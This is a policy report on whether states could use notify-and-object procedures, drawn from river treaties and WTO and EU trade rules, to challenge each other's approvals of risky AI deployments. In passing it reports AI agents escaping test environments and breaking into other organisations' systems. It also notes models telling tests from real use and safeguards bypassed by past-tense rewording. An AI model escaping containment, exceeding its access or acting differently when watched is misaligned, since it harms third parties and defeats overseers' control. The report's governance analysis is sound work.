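# Notify-and-object procedures between countries for risky AI deployments

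## What is a notify-and-object procedure, and why consider one for AI?

A notify-and-object procedure requires a state to announce a planned decision to other states, which may then formally challenge it within a set time. Governments have written such rules for trade in goods, approvals of new products, privacy cases, exports of dangerous technology, and mines and dams near a border. The motive is much the same each time. A decision that is lawful in the country that makes it affects people elsewhere who had no part in it. An objection leads only to talks under some of these rules, but under others it stops the decision until a committee or a court has ruled.

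No worldwide notify-and-object procedure seems to cover the release of AI systems. Countries might use one to challenge each other's decisions to allow powerful models, but its usefulness would depend on how the steps work and who has a reason to take them.

### The five steps

A full procedure has five steps: notification, standstill, objection, reply and escalation. The case that follows is invented, but its rules come from the *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997), a United Nations treaty about rivers and lakes that cross borders.

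Suppose the country of Tarvia wants to license a copper mine beside a river that flows into neighboring Osmark. The mine would keep its acid waste in a pond behind an earth dam. Osmark's second-largest city gets its drinking water from the river.

First, before it permits the mine, Tarvia must notify Osmark and send the technical data it has, including the results of any environmental impact assessment, so that Osmark can judge the danger for itself. In this example, Tarvia does this on 1 March.

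That date starts the standstill, during which Tarvia may not build the mine, or let a company build it, unless Osmark consents. The standstill gives Osmark six months to study the papers, and Osmark can have six more if the evaluation is especially difficult. Tarvia must also hand over any further data it has that Osmark needs. Osmark's engineers ask for the flood records behind the dam's design.

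In August Osmark objects. It has to attach a documented explanation of how the project would breach either the duty to use the river equitably and reasonably or the duty to avoid significant harm to the other states on it. An objection that must state grounds from an agreed list and give evidence for them is called a reasoned objection. Osmark's evidence is that the river has twice in thirty years risen above the flood level the dam could withstand. If Osmark had stayed silent, Tarvia could have gone ahead in September.

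The treaty now requires Tarvia to consult Osmark and, if necessary, negotiate in good faith. If Osmark requested a delay when it objected, Tarvia must also wait another six months. Tarvia offers a higher dam, but Osmark wants the pond in a different valley, and they don't reach an agreement.

Escalation is the step for settling an objection the parties cannot resolve themselves. Six months after one side asks for negotiations, either side can demand a fact-finding commission, with one member from each state and a neutral chair. The commission may inspect the site and adopts its report by majority vote. Both states must consider its recommendations in good faith. The International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal can issue a binding judgment only if both states have agreed to one.

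A weakness in the timing is that Tarvia may be free to start building at about the time the commission first meets. Unless the two states agree otherwise, the second wait lasts six months, and neither can demand the commission until six months after the request for negotiations. Osmark gets the data, most of a year, and perhaps a higher dam. It has no veto, but Tarvia still has a duty to prevent significant harm to it.

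If Tarvia had never sent the notice, Osmark could have asked for it, giving documented reasons. If Tarvia had refused, Osmark could have demanded talks and a six-month pause. If Tarvia had declared the project a matter of the utmost urgency for public health or safety, it could have started at once and held talks afterwards.

### Four choices that set procedures apart

Anyone drafting a notify-and-object procedure has to decide what triggers notice, who may object and on what grounds, and whether an objection leads to talks, a delay, a block or a ruling. Two trade procedures differ widely on these points.

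The first belongs to the World Trade Organization (WTO), through which most countries agree on trade rules. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a member that proposes a technical regulation, such as a binding rule on a product's safety or labelling, must notify the other members if the rule may significantly affect their trade and does not follow an international standard. The others get a reasonable time to comment in writing. The member must discuss their comments on request and take them into account, but may then adopt the rule anyway.

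The European Union asks more of its members. As the European Commission explains in *The notification procedure in brief*, a member state must notify the Commission of any draft technical regulation and then wait three months before adopting it. If the Commission or another member state thinks the draft would obstruct free movement within the EU, it can send a detailed opinion, an objection that extends the wait by three months for products and by one month for services. The Commission can also block a draft for 12 to 18 months when EU legislation on the same subject is being prepared.

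| Procedure | What triggers notice | Who may object | Grounds | What an objection brings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement | A proposed product rule that may significantly affect trade and follows no international standard | Any other member | Needless restriction of trade | Talks; a legal dispute is a separate step |
| EU procedure, as the European Commission describes it | Any draft technical regulation | The Commission and other member states | Barriers to free movement, conflict with EU legislation | Delay, and sometimes a block by the Commission |
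| Watercourses Convention | A planned project that may significantly harm other states on the river | The states that may suffer the harm | Inequitable use of the river, or significant harm | Delay and talks, then fact-finding; a ruling only by consent |

The column on grounds deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it determines which complaints a state can make. Osmark could not object that Tarvia's mine would undersell its own copper. A WTO member can object that another member's safety rule is stricter than necessary, but the agreement's test of trade-restrictiveness gives it no basis for objecting to a rule that is too lax.

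### Challenging a restriction and challenging a permission

The WTO and EU procedures in the table let a country challenge another's restrictive measures, which are rules or decisions that limit or ban a product or activity. Like the river treaty, a procedure for AI would have to let a country challenge another's permissive decisions, which allow something risky, including a decision not to regulate.

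Staiger and Sykes (2011), in *International Trade, National Treatment, and Domestic Regulation*, point out that WTO rules and disputes centre on regulation that is too strict, even though formal economic models suggest a possible race to the bottom, with countries regulating too little in order to compete. They attribute this to large countries' incentive to use product standards against imports once trade agreements have limited their tariffs.

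Delay harms different people depending on whether a country is challenging a restriction or an approval. If Osmark drafts a ban on a solvent that may cause cancer and has to wait three months, exporters keep selling it there and workers keep breathing it during that time. If Tarvia instead plans to approve the solvent and Osmark may challenge the approval, nobody sells it in Tarvia during the standstill, so the delay protects workers but the manufacturer loses sales. A safety regulator would therefore resent a long standstill on a ban but want one on an approval.

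The incentive to complain also differs from that in trade. A firm that loses a foreign market can estimate its lost sales and take the figure to its trade ministry. Most people whom a bad AI approval will harm don't know it yet, and they may never trace the harm back to the decision. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Governments probably have less incentive to object in such cases too. A government whose own firms compete with the product is an exception, but it may object for the wrong reasons. A list of permitted grounds and a requirement for evidence therefore matter at least as much here as in trade.

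An urgency exception needs much tighter limits in a procedure for approvals than in one for restrictions. A WTO member may skip the usual notice and comment when an urgent health or safety problem arises, and an EU country may skip the standstill if the Commission accepts that its case is urgent. These exceptions protect the public because they speed up restrictions. The same exception for approvals would speed up the risk, though it can still be justified, for example when a dam would prevent a flood.

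A harder problem is that governments often allow an activity without putting anything in writing, so they have no draft text to send to other governments, as they would with a ban. The *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a model for states from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, deal with this by requiring every state to make hazardous activities subject to prior authorisation, so that there is always a decision to notify other states about. The authorising state must wait up to six months for an answer from the state at risk and must consult it on request, but may still go ahead if they fail to agree. The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes "through [its] physical consequences". That plainly includes a burst dam, but it is doubtful that it includes a computer program helping somebody in a third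 country to write malicious software.

### What is different about AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering medical questions and analysing images. Many developers keep such a model on their own computers and let customers use it over the internet, so they can watch for misuse, correct faults for everyone at once, and switch the model off.

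In an open-weight release, the developer gives up that control by publishing the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. Anyone can then download the model, run it and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. A website can delete its copy, but copies elsewhere survive, so Bengio and colleagues treat such releases as irreversible. A successful objection a week after an open-weight release would achieve very little.

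Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its release. Testers might check, for example, whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. This is AI's closest equivalent to Tarvia's environmental impact assessment, but it is less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that researchers have got past safeguards simply by rewording a harmful request in the past tense.

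The case for giving other countries a say is that a deployment in one country can affect people in others. Once a developer puts a model online, people in most of the world can use it within hours, unless the developer or a government blocks access. The state that approved the model, or did not stop it, gets much of the benefit through sales, jobs, tax revenue and a strategic lead, while other states bear part of the risk. Economists call harm that falls on people outside the decision an externality. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made this argument early, and added that access across borders may make a country's own regulation ineffective even at home.

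These harms need not be catastrophic. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, after the chatbot falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. Tran also imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model and gives patients wrong advice. A notify-and-object procedure would work poorly in either case, since hardly anyone could have identified the victims in advance. It is better suited to dangers that testers can look for before release, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

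Few countries make these decisions. According to Bengio and colleagues, 64.5 percent of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States and 24.2 percent from China. The procedure would work in either country only if there were a national decision to notify others about, and it is not clear that the United States has one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* records that the federal government has actively opposed individual states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. A government power to block releases was still only a proposal in June 2026, when the Institute for Security and Technology compared the plans of two leading US developers in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails its tests, while OpenAI's plan gave the evaluator no power to block anything.

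Even a country that bears the risk and hosts no developer has good reasons to oppose a procedure. AI's benefits cross borders along with its harms, so a government that delays a foreign model also delays a tool that its own hospitals and companies want. Poorer countries may lose the most from delays to open-weight models, which they can adapt without paying to train their own. Bengio and colleagues add that international coordination limits sovereignty, leaves less room for regulatory experiments and can be slow.

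The speed of AI progress also counts against such a procedure. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, and in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Waiting six months, the time Osmark had to review the dam, would use up more than half of that lead. A developer's government will notice this immediately, particularly if it doubts that rival states would wait too.

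The published record shows no worldwide procedure of this kind for AI releases so far. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries on cross-border AI cooperation, including recognition of certificates, joint investigations and enforcement against foreign providers, but not on a duty to warn other governments before a release. Some national bodies could raise an informed objection, but most have no powers of their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, and only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing in September 2026, but the international oversight body they had in mind was still only a possibility (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

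The closest proposal is probably a 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under its Article XI, any party could raise a concern about another, which would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Those deadlines suit AI far better than six months does. But parties would use the article to question each other's compliance with the treaty, and it would not require them to announce releases beforehand. The case for a notify-and-object procedure therefore has to be argued from precedents in other fields. Those that concern permissions, such as product approvals and risky projects near a border, are closer to AI than the trade rules are.

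## What can a country do today about an AI system that another country allows?

A government that thinks a foreign AI system is unsafe can act against it on its own territory without waiting for a treaty, even if the developer's home country disagrees. Several governments have done this since 2023, usually under laws that weren't written with chatbots in mind. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

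### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, made the first well-known attempt. On 30 March 2023 it used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on personal data, had not told people about it, and did not check users' ages, and that ChatGPT gave out false information about people. OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot without processing its users' data, so it blocked access from Italy almost at once.

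In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, most of them due by the end of the month, and ChatGPT came back on 28 April, four weeks after the order. OpenAI had published a fuller account of its training data, given people in Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. It conceded less on false statements, offering to delete wrong information about a person but saying it could not yet correct it.

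Italy's order against OpenAI is probably the best result a country has had from acting alone. OpenAI wanted the Italian market and controlled the only copy of the product. It also had no office in the EU, so any national privacy regulator there could act against it. OpenAI has since set up its European business in Ireland, which made the Irish regulator its lead authority, the one that handles a case on behalf of several countries. Italy could now repeat its order alone only as an urgent measure lasting up to three months.

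The Chinese developer DeepSeek cooperated less. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked what data DeepSeek's chatbot collected and where it stored them. The companies behind the chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, again under the GDPR. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but it remained on the phones of people who had installed it.

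South Korea's privacy regulator obtained changes from DeepSeek under the country's data protection law. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in mid-February 2025, and the regulator then found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April with a revised privacy policy and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training. In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May to comply or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, and in June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, which left the two American companies to decide whether to remove it.

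The case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, moved faster because the harm was obvious. Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X were getting Grok to make sexualised images of real women, and in some cases children, from ordinary photographs. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January under a 2020 regulation that bans online services from carrying prohibited content. Malaysia's communications regulator blocked it a day later under the country's law on obscene material. xAI first limited image-making on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing and would block the generation of such images where they are illegal. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia lifted its block with conditions on 1 February.

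Britain and the EU investigated instead of blocking. The British regulator Ofcom opened a case on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Because so many governments were pressing xAI at once, it is hard to say how much the Asian blocks contributed to its changes.

A country that blocks an AI system also takes some legal risk, since other governments may challenge the block at the World Trade Organization as a needless restriction of trade. An EU country that chose to legislate instead would usually have to notify its draft law and wait before adopting it.

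### The AI Act's objection procedure

Inside the EU, one country's action against an AI system can spread to all the others under Articles 79 to 82 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that these four articles did not change, so the original time limits still apply.

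Suppose a small company uses an image model that somebody else published to make an app that turns ordinary photographs into nude ones. The authority in the company's own country has taken no action against the app. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned companies from marketing systems intended to make such pictures without the subject's consent, and the Dutch authority decides to act.

The Dutch authority first evaluates the app. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall the app within at most 15 working days. If the order goes out on Monday 4 January 2027 and the company has changed nothing by the deadline of 25 January, the authority bans the app from the Dutch market on the 26th. It needs nobody's approval for this, but it must notify the Commission and the other member states without undue delay, giving the facts, the alleged breach, the risk and the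 company's arguments.

The other authorities then have 30 days to object, until 25 February if they receive the notice on the day of the ban. If neither they nor the Commission objects, the ban counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must ensure that the app is suitably restricted in their markets too. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the Dutch authority and the company and must decide by 27 March, 60 days after the notification. Every member state must restrict the app if the Commission upholds the ban; otherwise the Netherlands must lift it.

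These short limits apply only to practices that the Act prohibits outright.

| Step | Prohibited practice | Any other breach |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects the system | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Other authorities or the Commission object | 30 days from notification | Three months from notification |
| Commission decides on an objection | 60 days from notification | Six months from notification |

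Article 80 applies the same procedure when a provider has wrongly classed a system as not high-risk. High-risk systems are, roughly, those that companies and governments use in sensitive fields such as hiring, education or policing. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but still endanger people. The authority can order changes and must tell the other countries immediately, and the Commission then decides whether the measures were justified. Article 82 sets no deadline for that decision and no formal period for other countries to object.

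The Dutch authority could not have used these procedures directly against its colleague's failure to act. Under Articles 79 and 81, an authority can object only to a measure that another authority has taken, and leaving an app alone isn't a measure. If the app is on the Dutch market and the Dutch authority first proves a breach, it can ban the app at home and give notice of the ban. The lenient authority must then either object, which puts the case before the Commission, or restrict the app too. Silence therefore favours the stricter country, which is unusual and helps anyone worried about permissive decisions.

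No authority appears to have used the procedure so far. It has applied only since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, an authority can use it to enforce little besides the prohibitions and transparency duties, such as the duty to label AI-generated content.

It also doesn't cover the best-known chatbots. The Omnibus gave the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. ChatGPT, DeepSeek's app and Grok all seem to fall under the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these systems can send the AI Office a reasoned request, setting out the facts and the provisions it thinks were breached. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of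 the request and answer within four months, saying either that it will use its powers or why it won't. This is the closest the Act comes to letting one regulator challenge another's inaction. National privacy regulators keep their separate powers under the GDPR.

### The Commission and the models themselves

Only the Commission can enforce the obligations on general-purpose models, as opposed to the apps built on them. It has had this power, through the AI Office, since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these don't settle whether the developer complies, or if the model may pose a risk on a European scale, the AI Office can evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including the source code. The Commission can then request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of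 yearly sales. National authorities may ask the Commission to use these powers, but the Act sets no deadline for a reply to such requests. An independent scientific panel can also alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

The first test came quickly, in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks independently) escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July. Both handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The regulatory news service MLex reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received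 such requests.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. About five months after the first disclosure, it had not yet opened a formal case or ordered anything.

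Some lawyers also think the Commission has no power over the escapes, because the AI Act exempts research and the escapes happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's strongest AI regulator can do very little about a model that causes damage abroad before it goes on sale. Other countries would be in a weaker position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that only the EU, among the jurisdictions in its sample, legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated.

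### After release, outside the border

All the blocks described above came after people had begun using the product. This delay is tolerable for privacy breaches, since a company can delete data and change its forms. It is much worse for the women in Grok's pictures, and would be worse still for a model that helped someone make a weapon. The wording of the rules adds to the delay. Across the twenty jurisdictions in the same study, prohibitions addressed what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so regulators usually have to wait for harm before they can act.

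How far a national measure reaches depends on what the company has to change. OpenAI's objection form was for people in Europe, and xAI limited one of its restrictions to places where the images are illegal. A company can make changes like these and go on doing the same thing in a neighbouring country. The study reports disagreement about whether Europe's rules for models will have more effect abroad. One argument is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere, with full paperwork for European customers and less for everyone else. The other is that signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models may apply its safety measures worldwide, because the measures apply to the model itself and making a separate version for each market costs money. The second argument seems right for a developer that wants European customers, but it doesn't apply to one that would rather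 leave the European market. DeepSeek's reply to the Garante suggests that such developers exist.

Open-weight release weakens these measures further. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model on 20 January 2025, ten days before the Italian order, and by 29 January Microsoft was offering the model on its cloud service. This mattered little to the Garante, because its complaint concerned DeepSeek's handling of personal data, and a copy running on a computer in Milan sends no data to China. If the complaint had been that the model could write malicious software, the order would have been nearly useless. The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn or recalled is limited in the same way once the weights are public.

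A country can't prevent all the harm from an AI system by regulating its own market. Even if Italy blocked a model completely and every Italian obeyed, a criminal group could still use it to attack an Italian hospital's computers from another country, quite possibly one that allows the model. Italy could prosecute the attackers if it caught them, but it would have no formal way to contest a decision by the other country to allow the model.

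## How do WTO members challenge each other's rules, and what changes as a result?

Governments already have a formal way to contest a foreign rule before it takes effect, if the rule hinders trade. The 166 members of the WTO do this mainly under its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product rules. By late 2025 they had sent one another more than 61,000 notifications and raised 886 specific trade concerns, which are complaints about another member's rule that stop short of a legal dispute. Those totals come from *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements* (Lachmann, 2025), a study of how members argue about digital products. The WTO's review of 2025 reportedly counted 5,206 notifications and 40 new concerns that year.

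WTO members raise about one concern in committee for every 70 notifications, so most drafts go through without a complaint there. This may be because most product rules do little harm to trade, or because few governments have the staff to read them all.

### From draft rule to dispute

The duty to notify draft rules that may significantly affect trade also covers the tests and inspections a product has to pass. The short notice lists the products covered and gives the rule's aim. The government has to send it while it can still change the text. Other members can ask for the full draft.

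The agreement asks only for a "reasonable time" for written comments, but the committee of members that oversees it recommends at least 60 days, according to a WTO guide to commenting. The committee also recommends that governments normally wait six months between publishing a final rule and enforcing it. The European Commission describes adoption as frozen during the 60 days, but this pause is only recommended, and an objection doesn't extend it.

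Comments pass through enquiry points, the offices that members run to answer questions about their rules. Companies supply much of the content. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American enquiry point, tells exporters to send their comments at least two business days before the deadline, and to suggest a feasible compliance date if they need more time. A kettle manufacturer will read a foreign draft rule on kettles more carefully than a trade ministry would, so draft rules get a great deal of scrutiny that governments don't have to pay for.

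If comments don't settle the matter, a member can raise a specific trade concern in the committee, which meets three times a year. The complaining government states its objection, others may support it, and the government that drafted the rule replies. The committee can't order members to do anything. At its 100th meeting, in November 2026, members discussed 79 concerns in four days, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

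A legal dispute is a separate procedure. The complaining government asks for consultations, and if these don't settle the matter within 60 days, it can request a panel to rule on the case. Either side can then appeal, but the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since it lost its quorum on 11 December 2019. Its empty seats were still on the agenda in the European Union's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the case unresolved by appealing, unless it has joined the arbitration arrangement that the EU, China and some others use as a substitute. Lachmann reports that members have raised concerns more often since appeals stopped.

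### China's concern about the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and notified it to the WTO on 11 November. The EU's legislators were still far from agreeing on a text then, so a foreign objection could have changed it.

China raised a concern in March 2022, with eight points. It asked the EU to narrow the definition of an AI system and to drop a provision giving regulators access to a system's source code. The EU replied that it had written the definition to outlast changes in technology, building on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It added that regulators would have to give reasons before they could see any code. In November 2022 and again in 2023, China asked about the checks a system must pass before sale and whether the fines were proportionate. The EU answered that it had modelled the fines on those in its other laws, such as the GDPR.

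The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 with a definition that was still broad. Regulators kept their access to source code, but only when documents and tests have proved insufficient, which is a little closer to what China wanted. China's objection probably did not cause the change, since European software companies had their own reasons to dislike the provision.

Lachmann read the minutes and found that the EU explained its proposal to others but took hardly any input from them. Lachmann cites similar findings from research on an earlier EU law, where the concern contributed at most to secondary and technical changes and the EU's internal procedures mattered far more.

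### How often an objection changes a rule

Most concerns drop off the agenda. In *Addressing tensions and avoiding disputes*, Holzer (2018) examined how members raise concerns and which ones turn into disputes, and argued that the committee relieves trade tension before it reaches a panel. The dispute figures are consistent with this. Members have cited the agreement in 57 disputes, by Lachmann's count, and only 11 of these led to findings under it. All 11 had also come up in committee, one of them after the dispute had begun.

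A concern can drop off a WTO committee's agenda because the government amended its draft rule, because exporters paid to comply, or because the complaining ministry lost interest. Many complainants would never have brought a formal dispute anyway.

*The Role of WTO Committees through the Lens of Specific Trade Concerns* (Cássehgari Possada, Ganne and Piermartini, 2022) classified 555 concerns from 1995 to 2018, separating requests for information from challenges to a rule's legality. The requests were mostly about rules that governments had already notified, which suggests that the notices contain too little information. The challenges were mostly about drafts, and concerns about drafts were less likely to become disputes than concerns about adopted rules.

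Early objection may well work, but this comparison can't show that it does. A government that publishes its draft early may also be readier to compromise, and a complaint about an adopted rule more often concerns something the government has already fought for at home.

Official records of outcomes are of limited help. The first two rows below come from Lachmann and describe late 2025. The third comes from the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) and covers the years up to May 2026. The Goods Council sits above the product-rules committee and also hears trade concerns.

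| Where members raised the concern | Concerns | Reported as fully or partly resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on product rules | 886 | 25, or 3 percent |
| Committee on food safety and animal and plant health | 619 | 347, or 56 percent |
| Goods Council | 241 | 35 percent |

Food-safety complaints are recorded as settled about twenty times as often as complaints about product rules, mostly because members seldom tell the product-rules committee how a concern ended.

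The Goods Council decided in July 2025 that members should report resolved concerns. The first reports, that November, listed 97, which Lachmann describes as close to half. The share later fell to 35 percent, and stricter counting may explain some of the drop. In nine of the 97 cases, the government responsible for the rule had not confirmed the outcome. A member may also reopen a concern after reporting it resolved.

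Where no official outcome exists, researchers sometimes count a concern as resolved if nobody has raised it for 24 months and no dispute has followed. Lachmann questions this method because members stopped raising a concern about Indian telecommunications rules and later raised it again, and because some members have dropped a concern while saying that they still strongly disagreed. Counts of resolved concerns probably also miss the procedure's easiest successes, since the committee's minutes don't record when a government fixes its draft after a polite email from a foreign enquiry point.

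### Digital products and repeated complaints

WTO members raise concerns about rules on digital products at a much higher rate than about other rules. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) reports about 500 notified measures on digital products and 51 concerns, based on a keyword search. That is roughly one concern for every ten notifications, compared with one for every 70 overall.

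Lachmann's own database has 47 digital concerns from the product-rules committee, up to summer 2025. It includes the 28 that the WTO files under cybersecurity, artificial intelligence or the Internet of Things, plus 19 from other categories. Lachmann kept only concerns about the intangible side of a product, which excluded a dispute over the energy design of wireless chargers. The selection involves some judgement, and because there are so few cases, Lachmann describes tendencies instead of giving statistics. More than half of the 47 date from 2020 or later.

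| Member | Digital concerns it raised | Digital concerns about its own rules |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 3 |
| China | 21 | 19 |
| European Union | 18 | 16 |
| Japan | 17 | 0 |

Several members can raise the same concern, so the middle column adds up to more than 47. Smaller developing countries hardly appear. China raised 14 of the 16 concerns about EU rules.

After 2015 the complaints shifted from requests for information to criticism of the rules, and many exchanges became stale. Between 2017 and November 2025, members raised China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times. They raised a related Chinese measure 37 times over twelve years. At one meeting in 2018, both sides largely referred to what they had said at the previous one. Lachmann concludes that many of these concerns are political confrontation between rivals over security measures or flagship laws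 that the responding government had spent years preparing and had no intention of changing.

Some disputes do make progress. Other members acknowledged Viet Nam's constructive response to complaints about its cybersecurity rules, and China dropped one of its contested measures. Across all products, fairly few concerns keep coming back. In late 2025, the WTO reported that 11 of the 201 concerns under discussion in its product-rules committee were persistent, meaning they had come up at least 16 times.

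None of the 47 digital concerns has become a dispute. The broken appeal stage is presumably part of the reason, but Lachmann suggests that the complaining government may also want to keep the option of adopting a similar rule. The same caution could well affect AI, because a state that wins a ruling against a rival's release decision would be held to the same ruling when its own companies want to release an AI system.

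### Do objections weaken health rules?

Public health researchers worry that objections are too effective against poorer governments. The usual term is regulatory chill, when a government weakens, delays or drops a rule because it fears a trade complaint.

In the 2000s, Thailand planned traffic-light labels for children's snacks. Other members objected in a WTO committee, and Thailand later settled for labels that give amounts as a share of a daily guideline, which shoppers find harder to interpret. *Industry influence over global alcohol policies via the World Trade Organization* (Barlow, Gleeson and colleagues, 2022) examined a decade of committee statements about health warnings on alcohol bottles. More than half of the statements contained arguments the alcohol industry uses, though very few members mentioned speaking for it.

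The clearest case of delay is New Zealand's plain packaging for cigarettes. Australia introduced plain packs in 2012, and several countries brought WTO disputes against it. New Zealand announced the same policy in February 2013 but said it would wait for the outcome of those disputes, and plain packs became compulsory there only in March 2018. Australia won before the panel that June and on appeal in 2020.

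Defenders of the system reply that members remain free to regulate, and the law supports this view. The agreement accepts health protection as a legitimate aim, and an objection in committee is not binding. Chile introduced black warning labels on unhealthy food in 2016 after years of complaints from other members, and Australia never withdrew its plain tobacco packaging.

Both sides have a point, but the evidence can't show how much foreign objections discourage regulation. Thailand's food companies were lobbying at home while foreign governments objected in Geneva, so nobody can say which pressure mattered. Rules that officials never proposed also don't appear in the minutes. This chill probably depends on how many trade lawyers a government can afford, in which case Australia's victory would do little to reassure Thailand. In a procedure for challenging decisions to allow risky AI deployments,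 some chill might be welcome, because a ministry that expects difficult questions from abroad may examine a model more carefully before allowing it.

### Missing and late notices

The WTO procedure relies on governments to report their own draft rules. Some don't, usually arguing that the rule falls outside the agreement. When the United States complained about a Russian law requiring sellers to pre-install Russian software on devices, Russia answered that the law was not a technical regulation. India argued that its telecommunications rules were exempt because they served national security, until the United States pointed out that the agreement lists national security among the aims of ordinary product rules. China once said it had notified a measure on data transfers only as a gesture of good will. In November 2026 the committee adopted guidelines to make such voluntary notifications easier.

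A government that fails to notify risks fairly little. In June 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours such as clove, which came mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol, which American companies made. It didn't notify the draft through the WTO, and it enforced the ban after three months. Indonesia brought a dispute and won. A panel found that the United States should have notified the ban, and the Appellate Body agreed in 2012 that three months was too short and that the menthol exemption discriminated against Indonesia. This was the Appellate Body's first ruling on the TBT agreement's transparency duties (Prevost, 2013, *Transparency obligations under the TBT*). The United States kept both the ban and the exemption, and settled with Indonesia in 2014.

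Notifying other members of a rule late can do as much damage as not notifying them at all. Once a cabinet has announced a rule and a parliament has voted on it, ministers rarely reopen it for a foreign exporter, even if the formal comment period has just begun. Cássehgari Possada and colleagues propose that when a notification is missing, members systematically raise concerns in committee while the rule is still a draft.

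### Rules that are too lax

A WTO member could not use these procedures to object that the United States supervises a frontier model too loosely. Members can challenge a rule under the agreement only for being too strict, and they cannot challenge a government for having no rule. The agreement's preamble lets each government choose how much protection it wants.

The United States has had to answer only three digital concerns in Lachmann's database, although it is home to most of the leading AI developers. Lachmann connects this with the country's preference for leaving digital markets alone instead of writing comprehensive rules. China has had to answer 19 concerns and the EU 16, largely because they regulate more.

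A member can challenge another's rule as too lax only if it is laxer for domestic products than for foreign ones. Indonesia made this complaint when the United States banned clove cigarettes but not menthol ones. The United States could have complied either by banning menthol too or by allowing clove cigarettes again, so a health ministry would be unwise to rely on WTO law to make another country's rules stricter.

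### Complaints against a country that blocks foreign AI

A country that blocks a foreign AI system is in a weaker position under WTO law than the country that allowed it. The agreement on product rules covers goods, but a chatbot used over the internet is more likely to count as a service. Services fall under a separate WTO agreement, in which each member lists the sectors it promises to open.

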